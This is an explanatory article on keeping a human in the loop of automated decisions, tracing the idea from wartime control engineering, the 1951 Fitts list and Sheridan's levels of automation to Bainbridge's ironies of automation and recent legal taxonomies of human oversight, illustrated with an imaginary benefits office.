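# Keeping a human in the loop: from dividing work between people and machines to legal rules on automated decisions

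## What it means for a human to be in the loop

A human in the loop is a person whose contribution an automated system needs before its output can take effect. The phrase is now used mostly in debates about automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people or produces scores or recommendations used to make them. State agencies use such software in welfare, employment and bail cases, hospitals use it to detect sepsis, and armed forces use it to suggest targets. Lawmakers often respond by requiring a person somewhere in the process. Crootof, Kaminski and Price reported in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that more than forty government policies in the United States do so.

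These rules come from two traditions. In the 1940s, engineering psychologists, who study how people work with machines, began asking which tasks to give to each. From the 1970s, European lawmakers, for different reasons, developed a right to have a person, and not only a machine, make certain decisions. The vocabulary came from the engineers and originally described an actual loop.

### The control loop

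A home thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature the householder has chosen, turns the boiler on if the room is too cold, and measures again. Engineers call this a control loop. Its essential part is the return path, through which heat from the boiler changes the sensor's next reading and so the result of the next comparison. A boiler on a simple timer has no return path, because it runs from six to eight in the morning regardless of how warm the house is.

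A person can take the thermostat's place. *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969), a NASA-sponsored tutorial, gives steering a car as one example. The driver sees that the car has drifted from the middle of the lane, turns the wheel, sees how far off the car still is, and turns the wheel again. Bekey's diagram shows the human operator as one box among several, with displays feeding the senses on one side and muscles working the controls on the other.

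Engineers had a reason to take that kind of diagram literally during the Second World War. Gunners had to follow moving targets with power-driven guns, and designers wanted to predict how gun and gunner would behave together. Before the war, two researchers, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, had thought such predictions almost impossible, because a pilot who had mastered one aircraft would change methods on the next, perhaps without noticing. As McRuer and Krendel recount in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin still ran a series of tests on gun-layers in wartime England, looking for a law that connected their movements to the aiming error. If the relation was roughly linear, engineers could also apply the existing mathematics of servomechanisms (motors that correct their own errors) to the gunner.

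Human operators could adapt to make up for a badly designed system, but this adaptability also made any equation describing them unreliable. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, Birmingham and Taylor (1954) of the US Naval Research Laboratory concluded that engineers should design the rest of the system so that the human "need act only as a simple amplifier." They reasoned that people respond more precisely and less variably when their task is simple, at least over short periods.

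### From gun turrets to decisions about people

The phrase came out of this work. Anderson and Fort searched archives by hand for *Human Where?* (2022) and found its first clear use in print in a 1958 report from the same naval laboratory. They think engineers had probably been saying it since the 1940s.

The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) makes the common claim that "in the loop" was an engineering term for a human who could halt the system, and that policymakers then loosened its meaning. Anderson and Fort's history only partly supports this. Early engineers did want somebody to monitor the machine for safety, but Birmingham and Taylor kept that job separate from the human's role inside the loop. They saw the human inside the loop as a component that they would have replaced with a mechanical part wherever feasible, so the phrase did not originally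 imply human authority over the machine.

The phrase then spread and took on several meanings. In 1963 Joseph Shea, manager of the Apollo programme, listed "man out of the loop" among the catch phrases already in circulation. By 1993 machine-learning researchers were using "human in the loop" for a person who trains an algorithm, a sense that is still current and has little to do with approving decisions. The earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found dates from 2000 and concerned touch-feedback devices, not supervision. The three now familiar terms were in use for weapons by 2012, when Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* distinguished robots that fire only on a human command (in the loop), robots that a human operator can override (on the loop) and robots that need no human input (out of the loop). Human Rights Watch also warned that a system with a human on the loop is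 effectively out of the loop if the supervision is limited enough, a warning that applies well beyond weapons.

Legal scholars also apply the phrase to decisions about people. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, use it when a machine first sorts the cases and a human has some meaningful influence over the outcome of particular ones, including whether to grant or deny a benefit. They deliberately exclude programmers and designers, because a definition wide enough to include them would put humans in the loop of every system. Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They chose this definition because it matches how most regulators think, but they consider that way of thinking a problem because it draws attention to one person at one moment and away from everyone else who shapes the system.

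Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that most decision systems contain no loop. Data arrive from many places and a decision comes out, but nobody expects the result to feed back to the data's sources. They suspect that the metaphor survives because it borrows from the everyday idiom, in which keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing them without expecting them to act. A vendor can therefore advertise a human in the loop without saying whether that person controls anything, a practice Wilson and colleagues call humanwashing. Their point about control theory is right, since most automated decisions about people resemble a boiler on a timer, which runs without feedback. But the phrase is too well established in law and policy to abandon, so the practical remedy is to ask what the person can do to change the outcome.

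### A benefits office, three ways

An imaginary benefits office pays a monthly allowance to 50,000 households. Every night its software checks their claims against payroll and address records and flags any claims that look wrong. If the office suspends a claim, the money stops until the household proves that it qualifies.

With a human in the loop, each flag opens a case on a caseworker's screen. The caseworker reads the file, may call the claimant, and either signs the suspension or dismisses the flag. The household keeps receiving its money in the meantime.

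With a human on the loop, the software schedules each suspension for five o'clock the next afternoon and puts the household on a supervisor's list. The supervisor can remove any household before then, and those still on the list at five lose their payments.

With the human out of the loop, the software stops the payment and sends a letter. Nobody in the office looks at the case unless the claimant complains.

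On an ordinary day the first two arrangements might look identical to a visitor, who would see an official at a screen of names, some approved and some not. They differ when the official is off sick for a week and nobody covers. With a caseworker in the loop, flags pile up and no household loses anything, even if it really is claiming too much. With a supervisor on the loop, suspensions still go through at five o'clock every day, including the mistaken ones.

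Whether a person is "in the loop" depends on which decision is meant. All three descriptions concern only flagged claims. The caseworker who must sign every suspension has no part in the claims that the software passes as correct, so for those claims the office's staff are out of the loop.

### Gates and switches

The sick-leave test is an informal version of a causal distinction that Baum and Laux (2026) draw in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process can never produce an output that takes effect unless that person contributes. Baum and Laux call this person a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output when no outsider steps in, but the person can prevent, change or override that output. They call this person a switch.

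Older ten-level scales of automation treat approval and veto as neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux consider them different in kind. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI described a human in the loop as someone capable of intervening in every decision cycle. This is looser than Baum and Laux's test, because a person can be able to intervene without being necessary. The benefits supervisor, who can strike any name off the list, would meet the expert group's description but is only a switch.

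Suppose now that the caseworker signs two hundred suspensions a day without opening a file. Baum and Laux still count this person as in the loop, because the output cannot take effect without a sign-off: "the endorsement is a gate, however routine." If the caseworker withheld the signature, the payments would continue. In the opposite case, the suspensions go ahead unless a supervisor strikes someone off the list. A conscientious supervisor who reads every file and finds nothing wrong changes none of the suspensions, but would have caught a bad one.

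The gate and the switch describe a person's position in the process, and neither position guarantees good work. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone on the loop who is also systematically prepared to monitor the process and intervene, in a way that substantially reduces the risks. A caseworker who approves decisions without checking them is a gate but not an overseer. Baum and Laux therefore argue that an attentive switch, which they take Article 14 of the EU AI Act to require, can protect people better than the perfunctory gate that might satisfy the bare wording of Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. This depends on the person acting as the switch having enough time and information. In the benefits office, a supervisor with one afternoon to review 900 names is a weak safeguard, and if suspension is the default, a household goes without its benefits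 when the supervisor misses an error in its case.

Timing therefore matters, and Baum and Laux sort people on the loop into three modes.

In the synchronous mode, a person can step in before a particular output takes effect. The supervisor with the five o'clock list works this way. A list that waits until Friday still counts, as long as the supervisor can correct it before the payment stops. The paper's own example, "decisions released only after batch review", is very close to the boundary between a switch and a gate. The supervisor is a switch if Friday's list goes out unless they object, but if the list goes out only once they release it, the release is a mandatory sign-off, which the paper's definition counts as a gate.

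In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews decisions that have already taken effect and changes how the system will behave in future. An analyst at the benefits office might see in the monthly logs that the software keeps flagging people who have just moved house, and raise the threshold for a flag. The new threshold doesn't help the families who lost last month's money. But this kind of review is the closest thing in the office to the engineers' loop, because the analyst measures results, compares them with what the office wanted, adjusts the system and measures again.

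In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits before the system runs. The office might forbid the software to suspend any household with a child under one, or to suspend more than fifty claims a day. Every design choice limits later behaviour in some sense. To distinguish this mode from ordinary design, Baum and Laux require that the limits apply to a live process in a specific setting and that the person can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. They expect this mode to matter most for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, because their decisions may be too fast and too numerous for anyone to catch individually.

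Appeals do not fit neatly into this scheme. An appeals officer who restores a household's allowance six weeks after it stopped has reversed a particular decision, which the analyst with the logs never does. But the reversal comes long after the decision took effect, so it does not belong in the synchronous mode either. Baum and Laux limit their taxonomy to involvement while a system is running, so the omission is more a gap than a mistake. The gap matters because an appeal may be the only contact with a human that the system offers someone whose payment has stopped.

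One person can also hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a driver in a partly automated car, who must confirm each lane change (a gate), can overrule the car's choice of route (a switch), and may be able to adjust the emergency brake's sensitivity in advance, though no driver could step in once the brake fires. Combining positions is more of a problem in an office. The caseworker who signs suspensions all day may also be the only person able to notice that the software has gone wrong, but someone who works inside a process can lose the distance needed to judge it. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, and designing the screen to show where the caseworker's judgment differs from an outside benchmark.

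They treat a person's independence of mind as a separate question from their power over the outcome. A caseworker who reads the original file could in principle reach the same view without the software. A clinician who has used an early-warning system in intensive care for years may have come to see danger the way the system's models represent it, and will still see it that way when deciding whether to overrule an alert. Both may have full power over the outcome, but the caseworker offers a more independent check.

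### Safety and proper treatment

People call for a human in the loop for different reasons. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues separate two questions: whether human involvement makes the results safer or more accurate, and whether it serves values such as legitimacy and dignity that do not depend on accuracy. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for the human, including corrective roles, such as catching errors and bias, and dignitary roles, which concern respect for the person affected.

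The engineers' aim is safety, and evidence can show whether keeping a human in the loop achieves it. If the benefits office made fewer wrongful suspensions without its caseworker, safety would be no reason to keep the caseworker. The other aim has its own legal history. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) traces the role of dignity in data protection rules on automated decisions. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes an emerging legal claim to a human decision, made in response to the fear that machines are eclipsing human agency. On this view, a mother whose allowance is at stake may be owed a hearing from someone who can understand why she missed a deadline, even if the hearing doesn't lower the office's error rate.

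The two aims can require different people at different points in the process. The analyst who adjusts the threshold may prevent wrongful suspensions for thousands of households without speaking to any of them. A caseworker who hears every claimant out may give each of them something they value, yet make the decisions worse on average. An office that wants both results may need both people, but a rule that requires only "a human in the loop" doesn't specify which one to hire.

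Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for systems that only appear to involve human judgment, as when the benefits office prints a caseworker's name at the bottom of a letter that no caseworker has read. They argue that this confusion itself risks injuring people's dignity and also takes away a meaningful chance to contest the decision. A claimant who believes a person has already weighed the case has little reason to ask for a human review.

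## The Fitts list and the first objections to it, 1945 to 1969

Anyone who puts a human in the loop has to decide which tasks the person does, which the machine does, and which they share. Engineers call this function allocation. In 1951 ten American psychologists published a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, and designers have used it and argued about it ever since.

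### From cockpit levers to a research programme

Before the Second World War, psychologists who worked with industry mostly treated the machine as fixed and selected or trained people to run it. *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* (2021) uses classic experiments to argue that fitting people to equipment improves performance only up to a point, after which designers have to fit the equipment to people. New military equipment exposed that limit. At Cambridge during the war, Norman Mackworth studied vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events for hours.

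Roscoe (1997), a wartime transport pilot who became an engineering psychologist, tells the story in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*. In 1943 the US Army asked Alphonse Chapanis why the crews of certain fighters and bombers kept retracting their wheels after landing when they meant to retract the wing flaps. Chapanis saw that the two controls were side by side and looked almost identical. Crews of the C-47 transport, whose controls were well apart and worked differently, never made the mistake. Mechanics attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control, and crews of the modified aircraft stopped making the mistake.

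The accident reports had attributed such mishaps to pilot error. If the shape of a lever could cause or prevent an error, designers had to think about the person from the start, and that soon led to asking whether a person should be working the lever at all. In August 1945 the Army Air Forces set up a Psychology Branch at Wright Field in Ohio under Paul Fitts. He moved to Ohio State University in 1949 and began planning a study of air traffic control.

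The Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body, paid for the work. In the summer of 1950 Fitts and nine other psychologists visited control centres and manufacturers, and their team surveyed sixty controllers. They wrote a first draft in ten days at the end of August. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) published the result as *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, with Fitts as editor. They intended it as a long-range research plan and left the design of an actual system to others. But they thought any decision to build equipment depended on answering the question "What should men do and what should machines do?"

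### Who should watch whom

Fitts and colleagues described four possible futures for air traffic control. In the first, machines would do everything, and people would only build and maintain them. In the second, machines would still do everything, but people would watch, ready to take over. In the third, people would perform certain critical functions and leave the rest to semi-automatic equipment. In the fourth, controllers would keep making most of the decisions, with better displays and computers to help them.

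The second arrangement, which today would count as a human on the loop, worried them most. People with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, they wrote, citing Mackworth, and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm would not solve the problem, because a controller cannot take over sensibly without knowing what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before. They recommended the reverse, with equipment checking the controllers and pilots and preventing them from breaking basic safety rules. Railways offered a precedent, having long relied on people to keep trains moving and mainly on automatic machinery to guard against collisions.

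The idea that machines should monitor people was bold in 1951. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that commissioned the study, warned in the foreword that some readers would dispute it. Fitts and colleagues listed it as a hypothesis to test in places such as power plants and military lookout posts. In 1997 Roscoe called it a cornerstone of modern system design. Yet many of today's rules on human oversight require a person to watch a machine that is usually right, an arrangement Fitts and colleagues warned against.

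### The eleven statements

The list itself takes up about a third of a page. Fitts and colleagues thought that people surpassed the machines of 1951 in six abilities:

- Detecting very small amounts of light or sound. On a dark night the eye can see a match flare fifteen miles away.
- Perceiving patterns. Drivers recognise their own cars in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust.
- Improvising and using flexible procedures. A machine will try only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for.
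- Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters.
- Reasoning inductively, as scientists do when they draw a new principle from a mass of observations.
- Exercising judgment. An experienced controller can handle an emergency unlike any before it by drawing on others that were similar.

Machines surpassed people in five:

- Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely. In one flight experiment, blindfolded and disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft after they were shown the instruments.
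- Performing repetitive, routine tasks, without boredom and with fewer errors.
- Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely.
- Reasoning deductively, which includes calculation.
- Doing many different things at once. A person working at full mental stretch can attend to only one problem at a time.

The list later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) traces the nickname to 1970. Legal scholars have since used the label in criticizing human-in-the-loop rules.

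Many later readers treated the list as a design rule, but its authors claimed less for it. They wrote in their heading that humans "appear to surpass present-day machines", and they warned that they could not foresee what machines engineers might build. They admitted that some of their general answers were little better than informed opinion.

They also named several considerations that the list leaves out, each of which could justify giving a person a task that a machine would do better, or the other way round. One was cost. They thought there was probably a single best combination of people and equipment for any fixed budget, which comparing abilities alone would not identify. Another was training. Most control centres had recently installed new boards for tracking flights, arranged so that an assistant could not see what the controller was doing. Assistants had therefore stopped learning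 the job by watching it, and the government faced the expense of opening special schools. Skills could also fade, since a pilot who always used automatic landing equipment might forget how to land by hand.

### Two tasks in the control room

Suppose a controller is responsible for twenty aircraft near a busy airport and must make sure that no two are cleared to occupy the same block of airspace. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, and each new clearance means checking again. The work is repetitive and deductive, and the controller has to do it alongside other tasks. The list favors machines for work with any of these three characteristics, and Fitts and colleagues used this task as their example when they proposed equipment to monitor people.

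Now one pilot reports ice on the wings, is low on fuel, and asks to land ahead of eight aircraft already waiting. No standard procedure quite fits. The controller has to weigh this pilot's danger against the delay to the others, perhaps remembering how a similar aircraft behaved in similar weather. Judgment, improvisation and long-term memory are on the human side of the list, so the controller decides.

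But the second task also includes work for the machine. Once the controller has moved the iced-up aircraft to the front, the other eight need new arrival times and safe paths. Working these out is calculation, so it is a job for the machine. The first task may also need a person, because the machine can compare positions only if it has them as numbers. If the positions came from a cluttered radar screen, a person in 1951 had to read them off first, because perceiving patterns was a human strength.

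The answer therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the work and on what other equipment is in the room. The critics Peter Hancock and Stephen Scallen made a similar point in 1996, arguing that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in the list's terms and assign it accordingly. Fitts and colleagues also proposed that when work is divided among people, the best-informed person should usually decide. In this case the pilot knows most about the ice and fuel, but the controller knows most about the queue.

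### Comparable, therefore replaceable

By the early 1960s practitioners were complaining that a decade of effort had not produced a systematic method of allocation. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that the problem was the comparison itself. According to de Winter and Dodou, he accepted that the facts in every version of the list were correct. His objection, with the steps that later critics filled in, is as follows.

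To compare a person with a machine, an engineer needs terms that apply to both, and in practice these come from engineering: speed, force, accuracy and storage. Described in those terms, a human controller looks like a component with a specification. But if engineers can specify a function exactly, they can generally build a device that performs it, and they can keep improving the device until it outperforms the person. On this reasoning, anyone who can be compared to a machine can be replaced by one, and a designer who follows it will end up trying to "design the man out of the system".

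Jordan thought people and machines were complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, and machines are consistent but inflexible, so a designer should ask how each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

Fitts had stated much the same paradox a year earlier, in 1962. If psychologists understood how a person performed a task, he wrote, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a machine that performed the task as well or better. If engineers could not build the machine, that only showed how much psychologists still had to learn. On this view, every entry in the human column marks a gap in psychology and should disappear as the science advances. Fitts also said that he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list", and called the effort trivial and somewhat misleading.

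One step in the argument is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can compare how well a person and a machine do a task without being able to specify how either does it. A benefits office, for example, can count the wrongful suspensions made by its caseworkers and by its software even if nobody can say how the caseworkers decide. In 1963 people still had some protection from being replaced, since nobody could program a skill that nobody could describe. Machine learning has removed much of that protection, because engineers can now train software on thousands of past decisions without writing down the rule behind them. Fitts was probably right that engineers could reproduce a human skill if they understood it, but they have turned out not to need that understanding.

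De Winter and Dodou reject the paradox for another reason. They argue that the list already set aside uniquely human abilities that no mechanical description can capture. The 1951 text gives them some support, because its foreword quotes a reviewer's warning against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of human behaviour. But Fitts and colleagues summed up the human abilities as powers that machines could not "yet" duplicate. They were describing the technology of the day and did not claim that any ability would always be beyond a machine.

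### The list as a scientific theory

People kept using the list despite the criticism. A 1997 review found that the list, or some variant of it, was still the most widely used technique for function allocation. To explain why, De Winter and Dodou propose treating it as a scientific theory that accounts for the allocations designers have already made, rather than as a guide to new ones. They assess it against six criteria that cognitive scientists use to judge models.

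| Criterion | What it asks | The case for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Are the assumptions believable? | Designers automate mainly to improve performance |
| Explanatory adequacy | Is the explanation reasonable and consistent with what is known? | The statements do not contradict one another and rest on known limits of attention and memory |
| Interpretability | Do the parts make sense? | A reader needs no equations to follow it |
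| Simplicity | Does it capture the pattern in the least complicated way? | Several later methods need elaborate calculations even for simple tasks |
| Descriptive adequacy | Does it fit the observed data? | In aviation, robotics and driving, machines took the routine work and people kept diagnosis and planning |
| Generalisability | Does it predict new cases? | It covers physical and mental tasks, and pilots still mattered sixty years later |

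The list is simple and easy to interpret, which probably explains most of its popularity. A project engineer can read it in a minute. De Winter and Dodou point out that rival approaches stressing complementarity often provide no way to decide whether to automate a particular function.

Their argument for the list's descriptive adequacy is less convincing. Machines did take over the routine work, but the cruder rule of automating whatever the technology allows and leaving the rest to people would predict the same result. Some of the designers had also read the list, so their choices are not independent evidence for it.

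Generalisability is the weakest point. De Winter and Dodou concede that some of the eleven statements may no longer hold, but they argue that the underlying rule survives. Under that rule, designers must automate if the machine is better, and automation makes no sense if it is not. The rule stays true however many statements fail, because anyone can move an ability from one column to the other after the machines have improved. This makes their version of the list hard to falsify, which is the same criticism they make of complementarity theories.

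They also acknowledge that the list ignores job satisfaction, safety, changing workloads and the effects of automation on the people who remain. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected function allocation altogether for the last of these reasons. De Winter and Dodou reply that the rest of the 1951 report already described several of these problems, including lost skill and the difficulty of taking over in an emergency. They are right, but the objections still apply to the list, which is the part most designers used.

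### What is left of the human column

*Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (De Winter and Hancock, 2015) found that people now considered machines better than humans at detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities that the list had credited to humans. The study measured beliefs rather than performance. Its findings contradict the 1951 work less than they seem to, because Fitts and his colleagues had already noted that instruments could respond to wavelengths outside the range of human senses.

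More recent evidence supports the reversal on memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Fortune (2026) reported on in March, divides intelligence into ten faculties and proposes testing AI systems on each against a representative sample of adults. According to the paper, current models have a "jagged" profile. They may exceed most people in factual recall and mathematics but fall well behind the average person in other areas, such as learning from experience.

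Machines can now reason inductively too. Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could, but machine learning draws general patterns from masses of data, as de Winter and Dodou had already accepted in 2011.

The remaining human advantages on the list are improvisation and judgment. Fitts and colleagues said good judgment develops from experience with similar but not identical cases. If AI systems still learn poorly from experience, judgment is the human advantage that is easiest to defend. But that defence applies to the models of early 2026, and "present-day machines" now change every few months. A designer who keeps a person in the loop only because that person performs better would have to repeat the comparison with each new model.

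### Pilots or passengers

The early space programmes showed unusually clearly that comparative skill was never the only thing that decided who controlled a machine. NASA's Mercury programme, which flew the first American astronauts between 1961 and 1963, had to allocate tasks with almost no evidence about how a person would perform in weightlessness. Its engineers designed a capsule that could complete a flight automatically, with manual controls as a backup, and one carried a chimpanzee, Enos, into orbit before any American astronaut orbited the Earth.

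The seven Mercury astronauts were all military test pilots, and they did not want to be passengers. Other test pilots were already joking that the man in the capsule would be "Spam in a can". The astronauts pressed for a proper window, a hatch they could open from inside and a larger part in flying the craft, and they largely got their way. Their fame helped, because the press had treated them as heroes since NASA introduced them in April 1959, two years before any of them flew, and the public expected such heroes to be pilots. NASA would have found it awkward to explain that the automatic system was flying the craft.

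The Soviet programme faced the same uncertainty but made the opposite choice. Yuri Gagarin was also a military pilot, but when he orbited the Earth in April 1961 his manual controls were locked, and the code to release them was in a sealed envelope on board. A gap in skill between Soviet and American pilots does not easily explain the difference. Soviet engineers and doctors had more power over the design, relative to the pilots, than their American counterparts did.

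Later Mercury flights did provide evidence of skill. In February 1962 a faulty thruster upset John Glenn's automatic control system near the end of his first orbit, and he controlled the capsule's orientation by hand for much of the rest of the flight. In May 1963 an electrical failure disabled Gordon Cooper's automatic controls. He lined up the capsule by eye, timed the firing of the braking rockets with his wristwatch and came down a few miles from the recovery ship. Both men improvised when the equipment failed, which was what people did best according to the Fitts list. They could do this only because they had working manual controls and the authority to use them.

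By the time of the Moon landings, astronauts and computers shared control of the spacecraft. On 20 July 1969 the guidance computer was steering Apollo 11's lunar module towards a field of boulders beside a crater. Neil Armstrong saw the boulders through the window, took over the steering, flew past them and landed with less than a minute's fuel left. The computer still turned his movements of the hand controller into thruster firings and regulated the engine to hold the rate of descent he selected, although people often describe the landing as manual. The computer also had a program for landing automatically, but none of the six crews that reached the surface used it to touch down.

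## Supervisory control, ten levels of automation and nuclear control rooms, 1978 to 1983

Armstrong could choose how fast the lunar module descended because a computer adjusted the engine for him. During the 1970s computers became small and cheap enough for engineers to set up the same arrangement in factories, aircraft and power stations. Under this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, a person set the goal and watched while a computer controlled the equipment from moment to moment.

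*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the history of the field from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then modeled the whole loop, including the person in it, and then studied computers that help operators decide or carry out their decisions. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much of the work in the last phase. In the 1970s he was studying machines for use on the sea bed.

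### A robot arm under the sea

Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate. A remotely operated arm could replace a diver, but it was clumsy. Its operator saw the work through a television camera, often in cloudy water, and had to cope with delayed and noisy signals. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do unfamiliar jobs alone. Sheridan and his colleagues therefore proposed leaving the planning to a person and giving a computer the parts of the task it could handle.

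T. L. Brooks worked on one such system, called SUPERMAN, while writing a thesis in Sheridan's laboratory. To have the arm unscrew a nut, the operator steered it into place and recorded a short series of commands. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met strong resistance, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm let go and repeated the turn. Once the nut came free, the arm put it in a box. The operator could then press one button to have the arm remove the next nut.

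The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on a control arm or pressing a stop button. But by then the robot's arm might have moved out of line with the control arm, and the system had to realign the two before the operator could steer. Sheridan's group called this kind of handover "trading" control, and used "sharing" control to describe a person and computer working on the same task at once. Any rule that relies on a person to intervene works only if that person can take back control in time.

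### The ten-level scale

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Most people now quote a simpler version, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases both.

| Level | 1978 scale | 2000 version |
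|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
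| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the human a limited time to veto the action |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did | The computer acts, then always tells the human |
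| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked | The computer tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human | The computer decides whether to tell the human |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human | The computer decides everything and ignores the human |

The scale measures several quantities, though its numbering makes it look like a steady increase in one. From level 2 to level 4 the computer does more of the choosing. From level 7 to level 9 it always acts without permission, and the levels differ only in what the human finds out afterwards. A system can also be at different levels for different parts of its work, a problem that Parasuraman and his co-authors addressed in 2000.

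### The benefits office on the scale

The imaginary benefits office could run its software at any of these levels. Four are enough to show how the caseworker's power changes.

At level 4 the software recommends suspending payments to a particular household. A caseworker who agrees has to open the payment system and stop them by hand.

At level 5, the software stops the payment once the caseworker clicks "approve". This saves some typing, but the household still gets paid if the caseworker does nothing.

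At level 6, the software will stop the money at five o'clock unless someone objects. The person can veto the stop but no longer has to approve it, so doing nothing now lets it go ahead.

At level 8 the software suspends the payment at once and records this in a file that staff can look up. Staff might restore the payment later, but they cannot prevent the suspension.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters far more to the household than the step from level 4 to level 5. A manager who described the move to level 6 as raising automation by one level would hide the most important fact about it.

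The 1978 and 2000 wordings of level 6 also differ in how much time the supervisor must have to veto. If the afternoon is four hours long, the supervisor with 900 names to review has 16 seconds for each. That meets the 2000 description, which requires only a limited time to veto, but it is hardly the "plenty of time" that the 1978 scale requires. Anyone who uses the 2000 version therefore has to check separately whether the time is adequate.

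### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The scale describes who may do what, but not whether the person can do it well. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, took up that question in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, where a computer runs the plant and an operator is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. She thought that the more advanced the control system, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator".

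Bainbridge's argument starts with designers who consider the operator unreliable and try to eliminate the operator's job. Designers make mistakes too, and the operator has to deal with the results. She had no figures for how often this happens, and wrote that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish them because they were hard to interpret.

The designers also fail to remove the operator completely. They automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they "cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, often without much support for doing them. She based this argument on how designers work and cited no survey of actual plants. But she identified a real weakness in dividing work one task at a time, since nobody checks whether the remaining tasks make a sensible job.

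Two duties usually remain: watching the automation, and taking over when it fails.

#### Watching

The claim that people are bad at keeping watch had the best evidence. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments. In the best known, people watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and responded when it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter or more in each half hour after that.

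Bainbridge's conclusion that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" was too strong, because Mackworth's observers still caught most of the signals. But his signals came every couple of minutes on average, whereas an operator at a reliable plant might wait months for a serious fault, so the laboratory result may understate the problem in the control room. A few researchers had already begun to test people on tasks closer to real automation, such as monitoring an autopilot in a cockpit simulator.

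An alarm can monitor the process for the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge cited no study for this observation. The automation may also hide a fault. If a tank is leaking slowly, a controller that keeps refilling it will hold the level steady until it can no longer keep up, so the operator sees a normal reading for most of that time.

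Bainbridge then reasoned that engineers install the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, yet they ask a person to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time, so can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgment was too poor to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

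This argument is strongest when the person and the computer have the same information. Review makes more sense when the reviewer can find out something new. For example, a caseworker who phones a claimant may learn that the payroll record belongs to someone else with the same name, and can then correct the software without being better than it at analysing payroll records.

#### Taking over

An operator who takes over needs skill, and Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice that maintains it. In published studies of process operators moving a plant to a new setting, experienced operators made few adjustments and the plant settled smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct themselves repeatedly. These studies showed that skill mattered, but Bainbridge cited no study showing that physical skills fade without use. Her conclusion that an expert who has only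 been watching becomes a beginner again was therefore an inference.

Knowledge has the same problem. She argued that people recall what they use often, and understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. To support the first claim, she asked readers to think of a subject they had once passed an exam in and then ignored. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. The benefits office could face this too if its first supervisors are former caseworkers who have assessed thousands of claims, and those hired ten years later have never assessed one.

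Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge, who had studied how operators keep track of a process, wrote that they hold in mind the predictions and decisions they have made from the readings, not the raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build, so manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency cannot do this, yet emergencies often call for unusual actions. Fitts and his colleagues had made a similar point about air traffic controllers in 1951.

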